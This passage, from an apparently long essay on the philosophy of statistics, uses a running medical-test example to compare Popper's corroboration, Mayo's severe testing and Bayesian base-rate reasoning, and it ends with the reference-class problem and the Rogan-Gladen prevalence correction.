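He also insisted that the formula measures corroboration only if the evidence comes from a sincere attempt to overthrow the hypothesis, and that no formula can capture sincerity. Otherwise, he warned, it is easy to select favourable evidence. The test is a fair way of trying to refute "she is ill", since it would come out negative for 95% of healthy people. But in a screening programme the doctor tests everyone and conjectures that a particular woman is ill only because her result is positive, so the result did not come from an attempt to refute that conjecture. A sincere attempt would begin afterwards, with a second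 test designed to catch the first one's errors. Until then, Popper's requirement seems to rule out calling the 0.90 a degree of corroboration.

Popper could have accepted the figure of 1.9%. He objected to assigning probabilities to theories, but he allowed them for single events if they came from a testable frequency in a stated class. If 95 of every 5,090 people who test positive are ill, then 1.9% is the probability for someone about whom we know only that she tested positive. He thought a rational gambler should try to estimate objective odds of this kind. Popper and the Bayesian can therefore agree on the doctor's question.

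### Would Popper reject "no disease"?

Popper had a rule for rejecting hypotheses when the observed results are improbable under them. That rule does not justify rejecting "no disease" after a positive test, even though only 5% of healthy people test positive.

Popper needed a rule for rejecting statistical hypotheses because no finite run of results strictly contradicts one. A fair coin, for example, can land heads a thousand times in a row. Physicists still reject such hypotheses, and Popper explained this as a decision to neglect extreme improbabilities, by which he meant that they never explain a *reproducible* effect as an accumulation of accidents. He accepted that very improbable events may happen once, but a physicist who cannot reproduce such an event cannot rule out a mistake in the observation.

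One positive result is not a reproducible effect, and 5% is not an extreme improbability. The statistical hypothesis here is that 5% of healthy people test positive, so we should expect an occasional positive result from a healthy person. Even with results from the whole population, a scientist following Popper's rule would not reject the hypothesis that nobody is ill. If none of the 100,000 people had the disease, we would expect 5,000 positives, with a standard deviation of about 69. The actual count of 5,090 is only 1.3 standard deviations higher.

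Suppose instead that the same patient tests positive five times in a row. If she were healthy and the errors were independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 3.2 million. Popper's rule now applies, so her doctor should stop attributing the results to chance. But that isn't a reason to reject "no disease", because she may be healthy and have something in her blood that triggers the test every time.

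### Can corroboration guide action?

Popper described corroboration as a report on past performance. Salmon, in *Rational Prediction* (1981), objected that such a report gives no basis for predictions. An engineer has reason to prefer a corroborated theory to an untested one only if the theory's past success is a reason to expect its next prediction to come true. But treating past success as such a reason is the inductive reasoning that Popper claimed to do without.

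A doctor who treated people in order of corroboration would operate on the random patient, at 0.90, before the clinic patient, at 0.46, even though the random patient has a 1.9% probability of disease and the clinic patient has a 95% probability.

Popper replied that it is rational to act on the best-tested theory, even though nobody has good reason to expect it to succeed, because no choice is more rational than one that has survived critical discussion. The philosopher David Miller, his former assistant, has similarly argued that people need criticism to weed out bad proposals but do not need reasons in favour of those that remain. But Salmon's question was about prediction. Many theories fit all past results but disagree about tomorrow's. If none of them is more likely to be right than the others, it is hard to see why tests should matter to someone who has to act today.

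Popperians have a better answer in the medical case. The doctor can act on statistical hypotheses about the test and the population, which researchers have tested on thousands of people, rather than on the corroboration of "the patient is ill". She can deduce the 1.9% from these hypotheses, which gives her the right order of treatment. But she is still assuming that the error rates measured last year will hold next week. Salmon would ask why the hypotheses' success so far is a reason to assume this, and Popperians have no new answer to that question.

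### The Popper–Miller argument

In 1983 Popper and Miller argued in *Nature* that evidence cannot give a hypothesis inductive support. They accepted that evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability, but said the increase comes entirely from the part of the hypothesis that the evidence logically entails.

Write h for "she is ill" and e for "she tests positive". Logically, h is equivalent to the conjunction of two claims:

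- "She is ill or she tests positive" (h or e).
- "She is ill or she does not test positive" (h or not-e).

A positive result entails "h or e", so its support for that claim is purely deductive. Popper and Miller took "h or not-e" to be the part of h that goes beyond the evidence. It amounts to the claim that if she tests positive, she is ill. Before the test, this claim is false only if she is one of the 4,995 in 100,000 people who are healthy but would test positive. After a positive result, it is true only if she is one of the 95 ill people among the 5,090 who test positive.

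| Claim | Before the test | After a positive | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| h or e | 5.1% | 100% | +94.9 points |
| h or not-e | 95.0% | 1.9% | −93.1 points |
| h | 0.1% | 1.9% | +1.8 points |

The two changes add up to the change in h. The drop in the second row is no accident of these numbers. The change in "h or not-e" is always

−(1 − P(h | e)) × (1 − P(e)),

which is negative unless the evidence makes h certain or was itself certain beforehand. Popper and Miller concluded that the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence never gains from it, so probabilistic support is not inductive.

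The arithmetic is correct, but critics, including the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, replied that "h or not-e" is not the part of h that goes beyond e. Popper and Miller reasoned that the part that goes beyond e must share no consequences with e, apart from logical truths. But a claim meets that condition only if it follows from *not-e*, which in this example means it must be true of everyone who tests negative. A positive result can only lower such a claim's probability or leave it unchanged, because it rules out a negative result, in which case the claim was certain to be true. The conclusion therefore follows from the definition, whatever h says.

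The definition also excludes the claims people usually mean when they talk about going beyond the evidence. If the patient takes another test with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the first positive result raises the probability of a second from 5.1% to 6.7%, even though the second result cannot be deduced from the first. Popper and Miller could split this prediction in two in the same way and find that one part had become less probable. The probability of the prediction itself would still have risen to 6.7%, which seems to be all an inductivist needs.

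## The dispute over whether low error rates make good evidence

Like Popper, the philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks that a hypothesis earns credit by passing severe tests. But she measures severity by a test's error rates, so she does not take the base rate of the disease into account. Her critics say that, by this measure, the patient's positive result is good evidence for the disease even though the patient almost certainly does not have it.

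### Mayo's severe tests

Mayo (2004), in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, counts data as evidence for a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a severe test with those data. Spanos (2010), in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, gives two conditions for passing one:

- The data accord with the hypothesis.
- If the hypothesis were false, the test would very probably have produced data that accord with it less well.

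People reason this way when they check a car's odometer, an example from *Error Statistics and Learning from Error* (Mayo, 1997). A small fault would not show on a short trip, but its error would add up on a long drive of known distance. If the reading is right after the long drive, the driver has good grounds for thinking the odometer is sound. A correct reading after the short trip is much weaker evidence, because a faulty odometer would probably have given one too.

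Spanos works through a case with numbers. Suppose that 50.3% of 2,000 randomly chosen newborns are boys. The claim that boys make up at most 51.73% of all births passes with a severity of 0.90: if the true share were higher, a sample of this size would have at least a 90% chance of containing more boys than this one did. The claim that boys make up at most 50.1% passes with a severity of only 0.43. So the same sample is good evidence for the cautious claim and poor evidence for the bold one. (Spanos goes on to read the 0.90 as evidence that the share is *at least* 51.73%. This looks like a slip, since a sample with 50.3% boys can hardly show that.)

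Mayo calls her approach *error statistics*. It builds on significance tests and related methods, now often called classical or frequentist statistics, that Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed in the first half of the twentieth century. These methods assign probabilities to the possible results of a test, but they assign a probability to a hypothesis only when it can be based on an objective frequency.

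The second condition separates Mayo from people who ask only how well the data fit. If a researcher tries 20 useless treatments, each with a 5% chance of looking effective by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look effective. If the researcher reports only the best result, the data may fit "this treatment works" as well as data from a single planned trial would. But the hypothesis has not passed a severe test, because the procedure would probably have produced a "success" even if the treatment were useless. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* describes low long-run error rates as necessary but not sufficient on Mayo's account.

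A positive result accords with the hypothesis that the patient is ill, and if she were healthy, the test would have had a 95% chance of coming out negative. The hypothesis therefore seems to pass with a severity of 0.95. This figure is the same for the randomly chosen patient and the clinic patient, whereas Popper's formula for severity gave them different scores.

### Howson's counterexample

Howson (1997), in *Error Probabilities in Error*, claimed that a simple counterexample shows Mayo's rule of inference to be unsound. Colin Howson was a Bayesian philosopher at the London School of Economics, and his counterexample is almost exactly the running example. According to *Howson's Argument Against the Severity Requirement* (2011), a blog post that reconstructs the argument, the only difference is that Howson's test never misses a case. A randomly chosen person tests positive. In outline,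 the argument is:

1. By Mayo's rule, the result is good evidence that she is ill.
2. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that she is ill is about 2%.
3. There cannot be good evidence for a hypothesis that is so improbable.
4. Bayes's theorem gives the right answer in this case, so Mayo's rule gives the wrong one.

Anyone who believed every positive from this test would be wrong about 98 times in 100. In a later book, which Dethier quotes, Howson said that a 2% chance could be good grounds only in a "Pickwickian sense" of "good". Others have since used the example, including Sprenger, who in 2017 drew on it and other arguments to conclude that significance testing is "logically invalid".

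The third step is open to an obvious objection. If "good evidence" means strong support, there can be good evidence for an improbable hypothesis, since the positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 20 on Howson's figures. But Mayo cannot use this defence, because she says that when a hypothesis passes a severe test, the evidence indicates that it is *correct*, a much stronger claim than that it is less improbable than before.

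### When the frequency is known

One reply is that Howson applied the wrong method to his example. A randomly chosen person being ill is an event with a known frequency, like drawing the queen of hearts from a pack. Error statisticians accept the use of Bayes's theorem for such events. They object to using it for hypotheses such as laws of nature, because nobody draws laws at random from a population in which a known share are true. Mayo says that error statisticians can also use a prior when a frequency supplies one.

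According to Spanos, the medical example leaves nothing for a statistical test to discover about the population. A test is meant to teach us about an unknown feature of the process that produced the data, such as the share of boys among all births. In the example, we already know what share of the population falls into each cell of the table, and the 1.9% follows by deduction. The patient's result would in any case be a sample of one. A proper statistical hypothesis might be "at most 5% of people who test positive are ill", and a researcher would need a large random sample to test it. Spanos also argues that the model doesn't apply to a patient who asked for the test herself, because it describes people chosen at random.

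Dethier found this exception in the founding texts, so it was not invented to escape the counterexample. Fisher distinguished cases where the data allow scientists to apply Bayes's theorem from cases where they can use a significance test to discredit a hypothesis. Pearson recalled in 1962 that he and Neyman knew prior information mattered but thought scientists could seldom put a reliable number on it. Modern textbooks also define statistical inference in a way that excludes the running example.

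The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* points out that the calculation is still valid if the probabilities are just frequencies in a population of patients. It therefore doesn't require anyone to have degrees of belief.

Howson anticipated the objection and gave two answers. The first is that any hypothesis can be a random variable in a suitable mathematical model. The second is that the patient's hypothesis meets the conditions for a severe test, whether or not philosophers of science usually discuss hypotheses of that kind. Dethier rejects the second answer because a rule's implications outside its stated domain do not make it unsound. Odd results for strings of symbols that are not well-formed formulas, for example, do not make first-order logic unsound. The first answer is better, since nothing in the mathematics of probability distinguishes a hypothesis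 about a patient from one about a law of nature. But a classical statistician can distinguish them on other grounds, by holding either that probabilities are frequencies or that a scientist needs something like a known frequency to justify a prior. Dethier concludes that the charge of unsoundness rests on a misunderstanding of classical statistics.

That seems right about classical statistics, but Mayo's own position is less clear-cut. Dethier quotes a sentence in which she allows frequency-based priors, but immediately after it she denies that the rate of disease in the population is an appropriate prior for the question the error statistician is asking. She also applies severity to individuals, as when she describes testing whether strep is the cause of someone's sore throat. Her *Response to Howson and Laudan* (1997) restates a claim about one student as a statistical hypothesis about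 the student's probability of passing an exam. "The patient is ill" could be restated in the same way as "the patient's probability of testing positive is 95%". Severe testing would then apply to Howson's example, and Mayo would need another answer to it.

### Which hypothesis passed?

Mayo gives another answer for breast-cancer screening. Suppose that women with breast cancer almost always get an abnormal result, that 1% of women with no breast disease also get one, and that 1 woman in 2,000 in the age group has cancer. If we compare only these two conditions, the probability of cancer after an abnormal result is about 5%. Mayo denies that "she has cancer" has passed a severe test, because benign breast conditions may often produce an abnormal result too. If they do, the test had little chance of exposing the error of calling a benign condition cancer. The weaker claim that she has some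 breast disease has passed a severe test.

In the earlier example of the antibody that triggers the test, "She is ill" is not well tested, because a healthy carrier would have tested negative only 59% of the time. But "She is ill or carries the antibody" passes with a severity of 0.99, because only 1% of other people test positive. This second claim is also probable. Of the 5,090 positives per 100,000 people, about 4,190 (82%) come from people who are ill or carry the antibody. In this case, asking carefully what the test has ruled out leads to a claim that a Bayesian would also accept.

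But the agreement depends on how common carriers are, and Howson can remove carriers from the example by stipulating that every healthy person has the same 5% chance of testing positive. Mayo concedes that his argument can then be used against any claim she says has passed a severe test, including "some disease". She stops contesting the details of the example and says instead that she and the Bayesian have different aims.

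### How probable, or how well probed?

According to Mayo, scientists evaluating a hypothesis want to know whether it is warranted, not its posterior probability. In her view, a hypothesis is warranted only if someone has done a good job of ruling out the ways it could be wrong. If Howson reported his degree of belief, she would want to know whether the belief was warranted, and to judge that she would need to know how often his way of forming beliefs leads to error.

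Mayo argues that the breast-screening example supports this. Screening is meant to avoid false reassurance, so nobody should tell a woman that she is free of disease unless a demanding test has ruled disease out. Yet if the evidence always indicates whichever hypothesis is more probable, a Bayesian laboratory will tell every woman that she is healthy, even after an abnormal result. Mayo cites a 1997 *Newsweek* report that only 2.5% of women in their forties with abnormal mammograms turned out to have cancer. On Howson's reading, she says, those mammograms indicated that the women were healthy, and the follow-up that found the cancers would not have been warranted.

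This is a good objection to using firmness to measure what a result indicates, but a Bayesian doctor can largely answer it. She can say that the abnormal mammogram is evidence of cancer, and that a 2.5% chance of cancer is ample reason for another scan. She can accept Bayes's theorem without sending home everyone who is probably healthy.

The philosopher of science Peter Achinstein also objects to Mayo's account, though not because he wants her to accept subjective degrees of belief. In *Induction and Severe Testing*, Achinstein (2010) agrees with her that whether something is evidence for a hypothesis is an objective, empirical fact. But in a passage Dethier quotes, he says he cannot see what passing a severe test has to do with "providing a good reason to believe" the hypothesis. Achinstein holds that evidence must provide such a reason, and that it can do so only if the probability of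 the hypothesis given the evidence is greater than one half. With a lower threshold, the same facts could be a good reason to believe both a hypothesis and its negation.

The patient's 1.9% is far below that threshold, and a more severe test would not necessarily produce a probability above it. In an example of Achinstein's that Spanos discusses, 1 person in 10 million has a disease. The test detects 80% of cases and gives a false positive to only 1 healthy person in 50,000. If a woman tests positive, her odds of having the disease are multiplied by 40,000, and the hypothesis "she is ill" would seem to pass with a severity of 0.99998. But the probability that she is ill is only 0.4%.

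### Lotteries and truth-tracking

Dethier thinks Achinstein's objection rests on the premise that posterior probabilities are what we care about, and says the critics have given no argument for this premise. Many epistemologists would deny it because they think we care about knowledge instead, and a belief can be extremely probable without being knowledge.

The standard example is a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner. Before someone with one ticket hears the result, the probability that her ticket has lost is 99.99%, but many philosophers think something is wrong with simply believing that it has lost. She would believe this even if she held the winning ticket. Her belief does not track the truth, and philosophers explain this in different ways. On one account, a belief must be sensitive, meaning that she would not hold it if it were false. On another, it must be safe, meaning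 that if she holds it, it could not easily be false. On a third, an error must be abnormal enough to call for an explanation.

Dethier then describes a man named John who decides to throw his lottery ticket away if more than 10,000 tickets have been sold, and to keep it otherwise. Suppose that there is a 70% chance of such high sales, and that the number sold turns out to be 20,000. John concludes that he has lost. Compare his belief with the belief of a doctor who concludes from a positive test that the randomly chosen patient is ill:

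| Belief | Probability that it is true | Chance of reaching it if it is true | Chance of reaching it if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| John: "My ticket lost" | 99.995% | 70% | 70% |
| Doctor: "She is ill" | 1.9% | 95% | 5% |

John is almost certainly right, but his procedure gives him no information about his own ticket, since he would throw away a winner as often as a loser. This can be seen in the last two columns but not in the posterior. Dethier concludes that error rates measure something that knowledge requires and that we therefore have reason to care about.

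The argument shows that we care about more than a high posterior, but it does not justify the doctor's belief. Dethier claims only that good error rates are necessary for knowledge and allows that a high posterior may be necessary too. Achinstein could accept everything said about John and still say that the positive result is no reason to believe that the patient is ill. The three accounts of truth-tracking also differ in this case. The error rates measure sensitivity. Safety is closer to the positive predictive value, because it concerns how easily the doctor could be wrong when she believes that a patient is ill. With 53 false positives for each true one, she could very easily be wrong.

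Dethier's other criticism of the objection avoids this difficulty. The running example is persuasive because everyone knows the base rate and can trust the posterior, which is rare. The example does not show that posteriors are the right guide when nobody has a trustworthy base rate, as is the case for most hypotheses that scientists test.

### The student from Fewready

Mayo also argues that base rates can lead Bayesians to embarrassing conclusions. In Dethier's version of the argument, only 1 in 1,000 residents of a poor town called Fewready is ready for college. Isaac, a student from the town, passes a well-studied aptitude test. The test passes 95% of students who are ready and 5% of those who are not. These are the numbers of the running example, so if Isaac's prior is the town's base rate, passing raises the probability that he is ready to only 1.9%. A college that admits only students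 who are more likely than not to be ready will reject him whether he passes or fails.

In Mayo's original version, the student is called Mary, and students who are ready always pass. If Mary had come from a well-to-do suburb where half the students are ready, the same score would have made it about 95% probable that she was ready. Because she comes from the poor town, the probability that she is not ready is 98%. Mayo objects that an assessment of Mary should not average over the other students who happen to live near her, and that this way of reading the test gives her no chance to show what she can do. Dethier adds that, in the United States, where people live is a good proxy for their race, so letting the town's record outweigh a student's own result could perpetuate discrimination.

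A Bayesian has several possible replies, and Dethier finds none of them very convincing:

- Nothing in Bayes's theorem forces her to use the town's base rate as Isaac's prior. But most Bayesians would think it relevant, since the purpose of a prior is to take account of such information.
- People who start with different priors tend to agree once they have enough evidence. This is no help to Isaac, who has one test score.
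- Classical statisticians rely on judgement too. Here, however, the test's error rates are well established, and the prior is much more open to bias.
- She could ignore the town and use a neutral prior, but that would concede Mayo's point.

The example mixes two complaints. The first is that the figure of 1 in 1,000 may not apply to Isaac, who may differ from his neighbours in ways that matter. A Bayesian can share that doubt and change the prior for Isaac. The second is that the figure should not count even if it does apply. This is harder to accept, because fewer than 2 in 100 of the students like Isaac who passed would be ready. A college might still admit everyone who passed because it thinks they deserve a chance, but it would be wrong to expect most of them to be ready.

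Mayo claims only that a pass does not indicate that Mary is unready, which is a weaker claim than the example suggests. She allows that averaging over the population may be sensible for someone placing repeated bets, and she says in a footnote that the error statistician need not take the passing grade as good evidence that Mary *is* ready. A Bayesian who asks what the pass supports will agree with Mayo's claim, because the pass raises the probability that Mary is ready.

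Dethier thinks the example doesn't settle the dispute. It should appeal to people who see statistics as a kind of engineering, with different tools for different jobs, though they will want to know how common such cases are. It is unlikely to persuade people who see statistics as a kind of logic. Howson, one of the latter, held that a bad prior is no more a flaw in a theory of inference than a false premise is a flaw in deductive logic.

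### What remains in dispute

The two sides largely agree about the patient herself. Mayo accepts that the Bayesian calculations are correct, and she would add information about how common the possible conditions are to her report if that information were good enough. Howson's figures imply that a positive result is far more probable if the patient is ill than if she is not. Neither side has to conclude from one positive result that she is ill, and either can recommend another test. Dethier advises philosophers to stop saying that classical statistics commits the base-rate fallacy.

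Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "evidence". Achinstein uses it only for something that gives a good reason to believe a hypothesis, and Mayo only for the result of a test that would probably have exposed a mistake. A doctor can give both of them the information they want by reporting the error rates along with the 1.9%.

The disagreement is substantive when there is no frequency to use as a prior. To calculate the probability of a new theory of gravity, a Bayesian needs a prior for the theory and the probability of the data if the theory is false. The second number depends on every alternative theory, including those nobody has thought of. Mayo argues that scientists do not have these numbers and can manage without them by testing for one specific error at a time. Achinstein's question still applies, because a theory could survive every such test and still leave it unclear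 whether anyone had good reason to believe it.

A milder version of the problem arises in medicine whenever a doctor does not know how common a disease is among people like her patient. An error statistician can still report how often the test is wrong and which mistakes it has ruled out, but a Bayesian has to estimate the base rate before saying how likely the patient is to have the disease.

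## Choosing the base rate

A doctor can use 1 in 1,000 as a patient's prior only if the patient is like a random draw from the population. Otherwise, the doctor can first find out why the patient took the test. The doctor can then start with the rate of disease in the narrowest group that includes the patient and has usable data, and adjust it for whatever else is known about the patient.

### Why the patient took the test

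Two patients test positive on this report's example test, which has a likelihood ratio of 19. The first took it in a screening programme that tests everyone, so her prior is the population base rate of 0.1%, and her posterior is 1.9%. The second saw her doctor about a rash and a fever. Suppose that 10% of people with those symptoms have the disease. Her prior odds are then 1 to 9, the positive result raises them to 19 to 9, and her posterior is 19/28, or about 68%.

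The priors differ because sick people are more likely than healthy people to end up taking the test. By Bayes's theorem,

odds among people tested = odds in the population × (chance that a sick person takes the test / chance that a healthy person does).

For the odds to rise from 1 to 999 to 1 to 9, sick people must be 111 times as likely as healthy people to take the test. Other ways of selecting people give other priors:

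| Sick people's chance of taking the test, relative to healthy people's | Prior | Posterior after a positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (blood donors, if most sick people stay away) | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 1 (screening of everyone) | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 1% | 16% |
| 111 (the patients with a rash and a fever) | 10% | 68% |
| 999 | 50% | 95% |

Once the doctor has used the symptoms to set the prior, she must not count them again, but she can still adjust for new facts. Suppose that, among people with these symptoms, having a sick sibling is three times as common in those with the disease as in those without it. If the patient has a sick sibling, the prior odds triple to 3 to 9 and the posterior rises to 86%.

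*Battle in the Planning Office* (Boumans 2007) recounts a dispute among statisticians over whether selection matters even in the textbook version of the problem. In a 1978 survey at Harvard's teaching hospitals, researchers gave doctors and medical students a question almost identical to the running example, and the most common answer was 95%. John Wendell objected that the "correct" answer of 2% assumes that everyone is equally likely to take the test, which the question never said. Medical staff know that sick people are more likely to take it, and 95% is the right answer if half of those tested are sick. Richard Seymann replied that the question told respondents to assume they knew nothing about the person's symptoms. In his view, a prior of 50% was made up and ignored the only base rate they had.

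Boumans defends the doctors. Their training discourages them from ordering a test when a disease is very unlikely or almost certain, and a common guideline is that tests are most informative for priors between 40% and 60%. In that range, a positive result on the running test gives a posterior between 93% and 97%, so a doctor who treats the test's 95% figure as the posterior will be close. Wendell and Boumans are right that the reason for testing matters, but nothing in the question implied a prior of 50% specifically. The shortcut also fails badly in screening, where doctors don't select patients by their symptoms.

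### The reference-class problem

In the second step, the doctor is supposed to use the narrowest group with usable data, but there may be no single such group. Suppose the patient is a farm worker under 30. The disease affects 1 in 50 farm workers and 1 in 5,000 people under 30, and nobody has counted cases among farm workers under 30. After a positive result, the probability of disease is 28% if the doctor uses the first rate as the prior and 0.4% if she uses the second. Neither group contains the other, so she can't choose between them by picking the narrower one.

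A reference class is the population whose base rate we use for a given case. Every person belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates can differ enormously. The problem of choosing among them is called the *reference-class problem*, which the logician John Venn discussed in the nineteenth century.

The doctor can combine the two rates if she assumes that being a farm worker and being under 30 are independent, both among the sick and among the healthy. Farm workers' odds of disease are about 20 times those of the whole population, and the odds for people under 30 are about a fifth of the population's, so she can multiply the population odds by both factors. That gives a prior of about 0.4% and a posterior of about 7%. But if young workers do the jobs that expose people to the disease, their rate could be higher than the rate for farm workers in general.

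Better data on the overlap would help, but small groups give poor estimates. If a researcher finds 40 farm workers under 30 and 2 of them are sick, the estimated rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 17%, which puts the posterior anywhere from about 10% to about 80%. Narrowing the class further makes its members more like the patient but leaves fewer of them, until the class contains only her and its rate is either 0 or 100%. So the data have to be usable as well as specific. According to Boumans, a handbook of evidence-based medicine has doctors ask whether the patients in a study resemble their own and whether the published rate is likely to have changed since.

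Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this difficulty arise for other interpretations of probability as well as for the view that probabilities are frequencies. Jonathan Fuller has proposed that doctors treat the probability for an individual patient as a *credence*, or degree of belief. Devanesan (2023) replies in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that this does not solve the problem, because the doctor still has to decide which objective considerations to base the credence on. That seems right, since a doctor whose credence is 2% can still be asked why she based it on the patient's job and not their age.

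A clinic with many patients who are farm workers under 30 can tell which base rate applies to them more easily than a doctor with one such patient. If the clinic follows up 1,000 of them, it should find about 20 cases under the rate for farm workers, and most likely none under the rate for people under 30.

### Cohen and Levi on setting the base rate aside

Some philosophers have denied that a patient must use the population's base rate when she considers her own test result. The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued this in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), as part of a challenge to psychologists who read their experiments as evidence of irrationality.

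Suppose a patient's symptoms show that she has either disease A or disease B, and she cannot safely take both treatments. A is nine times as common as B. A test identifies the right disease 80% of the time, whether the patient has A or B, and her result indicates B. Of every 1,000 patients like her, 900 have A and 100 have B. The test indicates B for 180 of those with A and 80 of those with B, so the probability that she has B is 80/260, or 31%. Bayes's theorem therefore supports treating her for A.

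Cohen argues that this is the right policy for an administrator who wants the health service to make as many correct diagnoses as possible. But the patient wants a correct diagnosis in her own case. If A is more common only because of facts about other people, she may reasonably go by the test's 80% and take the treatment for B.

But each of the 260 patients whom the test assigns to B wants a correct diagnosis in her own case, and 180 of them would take the wrong treatment if they followed this advice. None of them has any information that suggests she is one of the 80 who have B. The test's 80% accuracy is also a frequency among other people, so a patient who dismisses the base rate for that reason should dismiss the accuracy too. Cohen could answer that the 80% reflects a causal process in her own blood sample, whereas the base rate only reflects how many other people fell ill. But causes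 produce base rates too. A may be common because most people in her region have been exposed to it, and she may have been exposed as well. If she knows that she was not, she should still use a base rate, but take it from the reference class of unexposed people.

Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, made a more limited point in *Should Bayesians sometimes neglect base rates?* (1981), a commentary on Cohen. According to Dethier, Levi stressed that the people in such problems are usually not random draws from the population with the stated base rate. For a strict subjectivist, who requires only that a person's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, a frequency does not determine a prior without a further assumption connecting the two, such as that the patient is a random draw or that nothing else known about her bears on the disease.

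But a doctor whose prior differs from the frequency of the disease should be able to name the fact about the patient that justifies the difference. If she knows only that 1 person in 1,000 is sick and still uses a prior of 50% for everyone she screens, her beliefs can be consistent, but about 98% of her positive diagnoses will be wrong.

### Koehler's critique

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had exaggerated the fallacy. He read the experiments as showing that people almost always give base rates some weight, and give them more when the rates are reliable or learned from experience. Later work with doctors fits this claim. The Psychonomic Society's *Bayes battling baserate neglect in medical diagnosis* describes a study by Ben Rottman, Mica Prochaska and Roderick Deaño, in which hospital residents' diagnoses tracked their estimates of how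 common the diseases were.

Koehler's other complaints bear more directly on choosing a prior. He held that few real tasks fit the textbook model. Before using Bayes's theorem to mark an answer wrong, he argued, researchers should check the model's assumptions and ask what the person was trying to do. Wendell's complaint about the Harvard question is a good example. Real base rates are also ambiguous, unreliable and unstable, and Koehler wanted research on how people should use such rates. He added that people can sometimes ignore a base rate without losing accuracy because their other information already covers it. For example, if a clinic's patients have a high rate of disease only because they all have a rash, a doctor who has already allowed for the rash gains nothing from knowing the clinic's rate.

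*Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a commentary published with the article, called the critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. Another commentary, *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996), went further than Koehler and suggested that the fallacy may be undefined outside the laboratory, because it depends on clearly separating base rates from information about the individual. For instance, a rash is a fact about one patient, but it also places her in the class of people with rashes.

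That may trouble a psychologist who has to decide which kind of information someone neglected, but it matters less to the doctor, who gets the same answer either way. She can start from 10%, the rate among people with the symptoms, or start from 0.1% and multiply the odds by 111 to account for the symptoms. Doing both would be a mistake because it would count the symptoms twice.

Koehler (1997) stood by his criticisms in *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research*, arguing that "people use base rates in a Bayesian manner" was no longer an appropriate hypothesis for psychologists to test their results against. But a doctor estimating the probability of disease still has to choose a prior, and most of Koehler's criticisms are best read as warnings about how to choose it.

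### When nobody knows the base rate

Sometimes there is no usable rate for any relevant class, as with a new disease or misbehaviour by AI systems. Ignorance is no reason to adopt a prior of 50%. A doctor can instead report the posterior for every prior that she considers plausible. For the running test, a prior of p gives

posterior = 19p / (1 + 18p),

which she can draw as a curve. If she thinks the prior is somewhere between 1% and 10%, the posterior is between 16% and 68%. A reader who has a better idea of the prior can find the matching point on the curve.

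If the range is too wide to be useful, she can turn the question around and state the lowest prior at which her conclusion holds. For the posterior to reach t with a likelihood ratio of L, the prior must be at least

t / (t + L(1 − t)).

| Conclusion after a positive on the running test | Lowest prior that supports it |
|---|---|
| The probability of disease is at least 10% | 0.6% |
| The probability of disease is at least 50% | 5% |
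| The probability of disease is at least 90% | 32% |
| The probability of disease is at least 99% | 84% |

People who cannot agree on the value of a prior can often agree that it is above or below one of these figures. A doctor who is confident that at least 1% of her patients have the disease can conclude that a patient who tests positive has at least a 10% chance of having it, which may be enough to justify a second test.

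A doctor who wants a single number should average the priors, not the posteriors. Suppose she thinks the rate among her patients is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The average prior is 5.5%, which gives a posterior of about 53%. Averaging the two posteriors would give 42%, which is too low because it still treats the two rates as equally likely after the positive result. Positives are more common where the disease is more common, so the result is some evidence that the rate is 10%.

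### Estimating the base rate from the positives

Test results from many people can help to estimate an unknown base rate. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of it, and they gave a correction. In the running example, 5.09% of people test positive, about 50 times the true rate.

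Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set out the derivation. Write π for the share of people who have the disease (its *prevalence*), s for the sensitivity, f for the false-positive rate and q for the share who test positive. Positives come from both sick and healthy people, so

q = πs + (1 − π)f = f + π(s − f).

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

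π = (q − f) / (s − f).

The numerator is the share of positives in excess of what healthy people alone would produce. Dividing by s − f allows for the fact that replacing a healthy person with a sick one raises the expected number of positives by only s − f. For the running test,

π = (0.0509 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.0009 / 0.90 = 0.001,

which is the true base rate of 0.1%. The formula fails if s = f, because the test then flags the same share of people however many of them are sick.

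For a rare disease, the correction is extremely sensitive to the false-positive rate. Suppose that 5.09% of people test positive, but the false-positive rate is uncertain by 0.1 percentage points:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 4.9% | 0.21% |
| 5.0% | 0.10% |
| 5.1% | −0.01% |

So an error of a tenth of a percentage point either doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero or less. The negative figure means that the assumed error rates do not fit the observed share of positives, though this can also happen by chance in a small sample. An error in the sensitivity changes the estimate much less: if the sensitivity were 90% instead of 95%, the estimate would still be 0.11%.

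Chance adds further error even if we know both rates exactly. With 100,000 people tested, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.08 percentage points, nearly as large as the 0.1% we are trying to measure. Researchers would need to test about 6 million people to reduce it to 0.01 points. They would need a similar number of people known to be healthy to measure the false-positive rate equally well.

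The correction works much better when the disease is common. If 10% of a clinic's patients are sick, 14% will test positive, and an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate only to 9.9% or 10.1%.

Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. They take the error rates from a separate study, in which the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave 1 false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no infections to a rate well above the uncorrected 5.3%.

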